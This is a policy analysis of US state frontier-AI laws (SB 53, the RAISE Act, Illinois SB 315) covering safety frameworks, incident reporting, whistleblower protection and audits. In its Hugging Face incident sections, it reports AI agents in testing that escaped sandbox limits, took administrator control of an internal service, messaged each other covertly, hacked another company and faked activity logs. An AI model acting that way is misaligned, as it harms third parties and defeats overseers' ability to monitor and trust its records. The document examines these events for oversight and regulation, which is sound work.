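New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to US$10 million for a first violation and US$30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

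Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that took most of its language from California and kept some of New York's provisions. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and opposing demands from sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

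| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones only | The same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same |
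| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but it must describe the ten subjects "in detail" |
| Changes to the framework | New version and justification within 30 days | Same |
| Report on each new model | At or before release | Same |
| Summaries of internal risk | To the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | To a new state office every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
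| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million for a first violation, US$3 million for each later one |

New York's main addition is a new office, which will sit within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the office can write regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication duties, such as requiring labs to send it their frameworks. California's act gives no agency a comparable general power. New York may therefore be able to close gaps in the published information without a new statute, though the clause on further duties refers to disclosure and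 does not clearly allow the office to set safety standards.

Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and major owners, and the company must renew it every two years. The office does not approve the model, although the wording resembles a licensing rule. The penalty for failing to file is US$1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A company that did not file for a year would owe US$365,000, plus its unpaid share of the costs.

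### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke the law because OpenAI had not followed its own framework. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute began when OpenAI treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, the first launch it had classified that way, according to the model's system card. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but it applied the label as a precaution and activated what it called the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety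 research or hiding what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on substitute tests.

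Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

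The allegation is serious but unproven. A court would first have to decide what the framework required on the day of release, and OpenAI's reading is at least a possible defence. Good faith might not protect the company, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the separate penalty for failing to comply with a framework. A judge could still take an honest misreading into account, because the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

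The case also exposed a gap in the rule on changes. A company may be able to avoid an inconvenient commitment without amending its framework, by explaining at release what the framework meant all along. No court has decided whether such an explanation counts as a material change. If it does, the company has 30 days to publish a revised framework and a justification, and customers may have used the model for weeks by then.

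The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since.

### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

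Bonta's lawsuit of November 16 relies on older law, namely public nuisance and California's law against unfair business practices, according to CBS News and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither outlet mentions a claim under SB 53. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public enforcement action under SB 53, and New York's publication law is not yet in force.

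The state likely chose older law partly for its remedies. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, the Associated Press reported, but SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the state can use both laws.

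The investigation also shows how little SB 53 helps the state check what a lab has published. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power struggled to get internal records. SB 53 gives no agency the right to enter a lab and inspect its tests, so the state must rely mostly on company reports, whistleblowers and ordinary investigations.

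### Whether a weak plan is enough

The main objection to these laws is that a company can comply by promising very little. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar. A company must adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, but it chooses the plan and can change it as needed. Neither statute sets the level of danger at which a lab must restrict a model. A lab with high thresholds and weak safeguards could therefore follow its own framework and still release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back.

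Making a framework binding can encourage labs to write it vaguely. A lab that promises to complete six named tests before release risks a penalty if it skips one, so it has a reason to promise only "appropriate testing," which is much harder to enforce. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. When it dropped the promise to pause two months later, it therefore did not necessarily change anything that California could enforce.

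A framework can also include exceptions, such as the one in OpenAI's for when a rival releases a high-risk system. If OpenAI met the conditions it had published, it could lower its safeguards and still comply with the law.

Supporters reply that publication gives outsiders specific commitments to hold a company to. Before SB 53, a lab could publish no framework, or ignore the one it had without saying so. Now a large developer must justify material changes in writing and can be penalized for false statements about its compliance. Investors can compare the framework with what executives tell them, and people who sue under other laws can use it as evidence of what the company knew about a danger. Legislators can see which safeguards several labs already use, which makes it harder for a company to claim that a requirement to use them would be impossible to meet.

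The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives each side some support. A small outside group compared two published documents, found an apparent contradiction and got OpenAI to explain itself within days. But OpenAI could answer that its own text was ambiguous, and ten months later no public ruling has settled the dispute. The laws make it easier to detect when a lab breaks a specific promise, but they do little to make labs promise more.

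OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further and require monitoring of new models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such rules would set a minimum that a company could not lower by writing a weaker safety plan. They would also cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

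Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that these requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford the staff and technology to comply, but he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about small companies when it opposed state rules a year earlier. If legislators applied the US$500 million revenue test to the new duties, start-ups would be exempt until they had grown large, which would resolve much of this concern.

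### How much the penalties matter

For the biggest companies, the fines are very small relative to revenue. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about US$350 billion in 2024. California's maximum fine for one violation, US$1 million, equals about 90 seconds of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation, US$3 million, equals less than five minutes. At California's maximum, fines would reach 1 per cent of a year's revenue after five violations for a company just above the US$500 million threshold, but only after 3,500 for Alphabet.

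The total could rise if a court counted each day that a lab ignored its framework, or each misleading statement, as a separate violation. SB 53 does not specify how to count them. Nolan reported that penalties could run into the millions depending on how severe a breach was and how long it lasted. Even then, a company would probably gain more from releasing an important model a month early than it would lose in fines.

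Under SB 1047, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation that caused serious harm. The maximum would have been at least US$10 million for any model the bill covered, and it would have risen with training costs. SB 53's maximum stays the same unless the legislature changes it.

A public finding that a lab had broken its safety framework could cost it far more than the fine, by driving away business customers or helping other plaintiffs. That deterrent depends on the attorney general bringing cases, because private citizens cannot recover the penalties. Companies must post their frameworks and model reports online, so Canadians can read them too, but a Canadian regulator cannot enforce either state's law.

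## Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require labs to publish their plans and what they find before a release. Both laws also require labs to notify the state of certain failures, and SB 53 protects some employees who reveal failures their company kept quiet.

Incident reports can help officials limit harm during an incident, for instance by warning other likely targets. Over time, they also show which failures keep happening. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a near miss can expose a fault before it kills anyone. Companies know far more about their models than governments do. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that mandatory reports narrow this gap because companies may be reluctant to volunteer bad news.

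### What a reporting law has to settle

A legislator must decide which events a company has to report, how soon, to whom, who else may read the report, and what happens if the company doesn't report. Requiring reports on a broad range of events brings earlier warnings but more trivial reports, so it works best with a short form. A tight deadline informs officials while they can still act, but the first report will contain more mistakes, and writing it may distract the people trying to contain the problem. Keeping reports confidential makes companies more candid and keeps attackers from learning about unrepaired flaws, but leaves customers and victims uninformed.

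SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the same trigger, which they call a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 defines the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. It means any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
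- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The table compares the other terms in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amending text from the New York State Senate.

| | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) |
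|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same |
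| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same |
| Later findings | Developer may amend its report | Same |
| Public access | Exempt from public records requests | Same |
| Sharing | The office or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | The office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies |
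| Anonymized yearly summary | First due January 1, 2027 | First due January 1, 2028 |
| Federal alternative | The office may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard | Same, but the developer must copy its reports to the office |
| Penalty for failing to report | Large developers only, up to the act's general maximum | Same, with New York's higher maximum for repeat violations |

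The event that starts the reporting period may matter as much as the period's length. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company could argue that it discovered an incident only when its managers concluded that the event met the legal definition. New York's period can start earlier, once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, even if nobody there has concluded that one did.

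Canada appears to have no law in force that requires a comparable report from a frontier developer. The closest federal duty is in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, which requires a company to tell the privacy commissioner about a breach of personal information under its control if the breach creates a real risk of significant harm. A lab whose model escaped its controls without exposing such information would not have to report the escape under the Act. If the model broke into another company's systems and exposed customer records, that company would normally have to report the breach. Proposals to make chatbot operators notify police concern dangerous users, which is a separate problem.

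### The Hugging Face incident as an oversight case

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The first came in May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, when agents in training began leaving each other messages through an internal service meant for another purpose. Some also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to discover similar activity in a test of hacking ability, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

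A second alert followed on July 5. Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service, and they shut it down the same day. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6 and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other.

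Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

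After another internal alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated and found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were probably involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

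The first disclosure left out a lot. Forlini (2026) reported on July 24, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face*, that Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI published its technical report in late August, alongside a separate review by METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reported that the review covered only June 26 to July 13, and that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the problem.

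This did not address whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the warnings in May and June, which is the most important question for oversight. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. No outsider with access to its internal records has published an assessment of the decision to continue the tests.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California's emergency office concluded that the incident was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. There is also no sign of damage near US$1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply.

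Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the incident met all the conditions in that clause. They could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had used every available means to finish the task. According to Mission Local, the METR and Redwood review, published after Snow testified, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive.

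The exception for tests probably would not have excused OpenAI, although KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack assigned targets, and Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they knew, the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

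The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone arguing for a report could note that the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and that the agents did both. OpenAI's own report calls the capabilities they showed "a critical shift in the security landscape". However, the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and Arnold and Llerena considered this attack, with its limited cost, far from harm on that scale. Snow's conclusion is probably the safer reading, but no court has tested it.

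If the incident qualified, the reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew enough to trigger it. The RAISE Act was not in force, so its dates below are hypothetical. The two earlier rows also assume that what staff had found by then already met the definition.

| What OpenAI knew | SB 53 deadline | RAISE Act deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff link an alert to agents in a test | July 12 | June 30 |
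| July 5: staff find administrator-level control by agents | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

If the deadlines ran from July 5, a 72-hour report would have reached officials three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, and a 15-day report would have been due a week after it ended. An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, because neither law requires a developer to stop testing after filing one. If the deadlines ran from July 20, OpenAI's public announcement came before either deadline, though an announcement is not a report to the designated office.

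OpenAI learned in August of access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and told the Australian government on September 10. Under the same definition, access to a government website is a critical safety incident only if it involves injury, damage on a catastrophic scale or the specified kind of deception. If this access qualified, the 15-day period would still have been open on September 10 only if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after August 26. A 72-hour period would have expired by September 3 even if OpenAI had discovered it on August 31. Telling Australia would not have satisfied either state's law.

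### What the clauses miss

The biggest gap is in the reporting of near misses, even for the most serious security failures. If a frontier model's weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a model, the developer has to report it only once someone has been hurt, unless the incident also fits the clause on deception. Officials may therefore learn of an incident from the news before they receive a report.

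A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A small office could waste time on hundreds of trivial notices. Arnold and Llerena reply that sending a date and a brief summary takes so little effort that the duty can cover many more events, while the law reserves detailed reports for the worst ones. The triggers they suggest are unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. For less urgent cases, a company could send a short notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. This seems the better design, though the law would need to define "unexpected" carefully, since AI models often behave in ways their developers did not expect.

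The vetoed SB 1047 would have required reports of a broader range of incidents, within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a model's controls, neither of which required an injury. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right, but the incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

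The incident clauses cover models that a company uses only internally, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use, but the model must have exceeded the laws' compute threshold. The main model in the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so it may well have been covered. A smaller experimental model with unusual hacking skills might not be covered. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

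The summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state may not fill this gap. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law limits reportable harm to its own territory, so harm in another state or country can count. If an American lab's AI agents broke into a Canadian hospital, the lab might have to notify California, but SB 53's usual reporting duty would not require it to notify the hospital or any Canadian authority. SB 53's list of governments that may receive a forwarded report does not include foreign ones. New York's law lets its office forward reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments.

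Even when a company must report an incident, the report may give officials little information. It does not have to include how long the company took to notice the problem, whether it had seen similar behaviour before or what it would change before restarting a test. New York's office may consider rules requiring more information after an incident, which could fill those gaps. The office could not easily expand which incidents must be reported, because the statute defines them.

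The public can't tell how often companies have failures that the law doesn't require them to report. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A yearly summary with no incidents could mean that the labs were careful, that they failed to report, or that everything that went wrong fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

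In Congress, the sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act is reportedly rewriting it to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

When a company has no duty to report an event, or decides that the event does not qualify, its employees may be the only people who can alert the authorities. SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from punishing a covered employee for a protected disclosure or using a contract or policy to prevent one. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an escaped agent while working on something else might not qualify. An outside evaluator would not qualify because the clause covers only employees.

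SB 53 protects covered employees who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This standard is easier to meet than most of the incident clause because an employee can warn of a danger before anyone is hurt. If a member of OpenAI's safety staff had feared in June that the agents could cause a catastrophe, the law could have protected a warning to the attorney general even though the company had nothing to report.

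SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. The two dismissed OpenAI employees say they were fired over their contacts with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Even if they are right, the law would not protect a conversation with an evaluator as such.

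Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. The channel is useful only if those leaders act on what they learn, but it makes it harder for them to later claim they did not know.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask a court to stop it while the case continues, and seek reasonable attorney's fees after winning. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. Placing this burden on the company helps employees because employers usually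 control most of the evidence about why they fired someone.

Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects workers who report suspected violations of law to the government. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, as MultiState notes, but New York's labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Canada, the Criminal Code prohibits employers from punishing employees for reporting suspected offences to law enforcement, though this offers little help to someone worried about a dangerous but lawful model.

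### The federal whistleblower bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill responds partly to severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage staff from approaching the government, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It covers current and former employees and, unlike SB 53, does not require them to work on the risk of critical incidents.

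The bill protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. It also protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and of failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of casualties. An employee who reported poor security around model weights could therefore be protected before any theft.

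According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. Doubled back pay for a well-paid AI researcher might cost a company more than an ordinary employment claim, but a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford it. Getting the job back could matter more to an employee who wants to keep working on the problem from inside the company.

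Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say the bill already meets most of the standards for strong whistleblower legislation. They also identify gaps in its coverage of evaluators working under contract and employees who report violations of state AI law, among others. The second gap matters because the main statutes written for frontier labs are state laws. An employee who told Congress only that a lab had broken its published safety framework might have to rely on SB 53, which protects disclosures to a federal authority, rather than on the bill.

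Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, urged the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still before that committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January.

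## Independent audits of frontier developers

In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer did what its safety framework or the law requires. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave it to state officials to find out whether a lab followed its framework. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for such audits but don't require them, and Canada plans a certification program for AI products.

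### How an audit differs from other checks

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how an audit differs from a model test. OpenAI's own staff tested the model's hacking ability. A government institute such as CAISI could have run similar tests and measured that ability more credibly, but neither set of tests would have settled the Midas Project's complaint about missing safeguards. An auditor would have read OpenAI's framework, looked for records of those safeguards, and asked the people who approved the release how they had interpreted the rule.

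In certification, a certifier checks a product, or how a company manages its products, against a published standard and issues a mark that buyers can recognize. The mark is usually all or nothing, whereas an audit report can describe a partial failure and the reason for it. A certified chatbot might handle personal data well even if its developer cannot control the next model it is training.

The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study the risks of models, which is closer to testing than to auditing.

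### Three state laws on auditing

The table compares the text of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with state criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Enacted; registry due by January 1, 2029 |
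| Must a lab have an audit? | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| Who may do the work | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Any auditor; the state will designate some as "independent verification organizations" | From 2029, only registered auditors, for the audits it covers |
| Who sees the result | The public and state officials, with redactions | No duty to publish results | The client |
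| What follows a breach | Developer pays up to US$1 million for a first violation, US$3 million for each later one | Verification organization can lose its designation | Auditor can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general |

### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires third-party audits of frontier developers, on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the act follows the California and New York statutes (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), but neither of those requires an audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement, which is true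 for frontier models, though New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The audit covers one section of the act. The auditor checks whether the developer published an adequate framework and followed it, issued the required report with each new model, sent the state its summaries of internal risk, and avoided misleading statements. The audit does not cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. But every framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could check whether staff followed that plan.

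In a case like the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could therefore examine why OpenAI's on-call team let the hacking test continue on June 27. The statute sets the audit's scope, so a developer could not negotiate limits like those on METR and Redwood's review of the attack. But the auditor could find a violation only if the framework covered when to stop a test.

The auditor's report must say whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must also disclose who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

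Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy online and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can request access to the report, but that version may be redacted too. The audit requirement therefore gives the attorney general no clear right to the full text, which is a weakness because the redacted passages could contain the most serious findings. The act does exempt unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, which implies that officials may sometimes have one.

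The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or even 2029.

A developer that skips its first audit risks a penalty of at most US$1 million. Six specialists earning US$400,000 a year would cost US$1.2 million for six months' work, so a thorough audit could cost more than the fine for skipping it. The higher penalty for repeat violations and the likely publicity make skipping audits a poor long-term plan. There is no penalty for receiving a critical report, but there is one for failing to follow a framework, and the report could give the attorney general evidence of that failure.

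The act also lets developers substitute an equivalent federal audit if one becomes available. According to DLA Piper, a draft before Congress would have the federal government license auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a bill also before Congress would bar states from imposing new audit duties.

### What California's laws do instead

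Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was initially much more favorable to AI companies. The April 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI product if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the product, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft, analyzed by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission.

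Under the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for recognizing expert auditors as independent verification organizations. It must consider whether auditors have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of their clients' control. It must also set up procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work or have security lapses. Working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

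Each organization will send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and relevant changes in its funding. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as establishing independent evaluations of AI, but also as a voluntary framework. The second description is more precise, because the law expressly does not require companies to hire an auditor as a condition of developing or operating a model.

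A company that chooses to be audited gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from its AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard recognized under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a model helped shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the developer could cite its audit as evidence of care, but the audit alone would not defeat the hospital's claim. The hospital could reply that the audit missed an obvious flaw or that the company ignored the auditor's recommendations.

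AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit must register first, and the public will be able to report misconduct through the registry. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a lab follows its SB 53 framework would appear to qualify.

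Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop an auditor from being lenient with a future employer. The final law exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints against them.

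Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements. Virginia is moving more slowly and has told officials to study whether a system of verification organizations would work, DLA Piper reports. Illinois's audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, so in 2028 an auditor that no state has approved could examine a lab in San Francisco under Illinois law.

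### What an auditor has to see

A lab might promise in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to have a named executive review the results before release. It could then state in two sentences of its public report that it had done both. An auditor would need the dated test logs to check that staff had run the whole test on the version the company released, and would want to repeat part of the test. The auditor would also want to interview staff privately, because the logs would not show whether a manager had told testers to disregard a bad result.

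Logs can also be wrong. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of the activity logs, so an auditor who relied on those logs could have approved an inaccurate account.

SB 315 entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Test logs should count as materials. The act does not mention interviews or direct use of a model, so a developer might resist either. The auditor could then refuse to certify compliance, or explain in the report how little it could examine.

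Developers may require auditors to work on company premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. They have good reason to, since details of a lab's security or biological tests would help an attacker. But an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding that the company disputes, and another expert could not easily check the work.

### The case for audits and the objections to it

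Supporters of audits argue that labs make safety claims outsiders cannot check. That is hard to dispute, given California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas. Their other assumptions are less certain. They assume that qualified auditors exist, that auditors have a definite standard to check against, that they will report honestly, and that their reports will lead to better behaviour.

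Supporters often compare AI audits to financial audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told California legislators considering AB 1405 that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", Citizen Portal reports. He argued that registered auditors could create similar public confidence in AI. However, financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, professional licences and, for American public companies, a federal board that inspects audit firms, while AI auditors have little of this yet.

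Few people have the skills to audit a frontier lab, and several of the groups that employ them, including METR and Apollo Research, are already working inside one. The shortage should be manageable while the law covers only a handful of companies, but it would worsen if many more crossed its thresholds.

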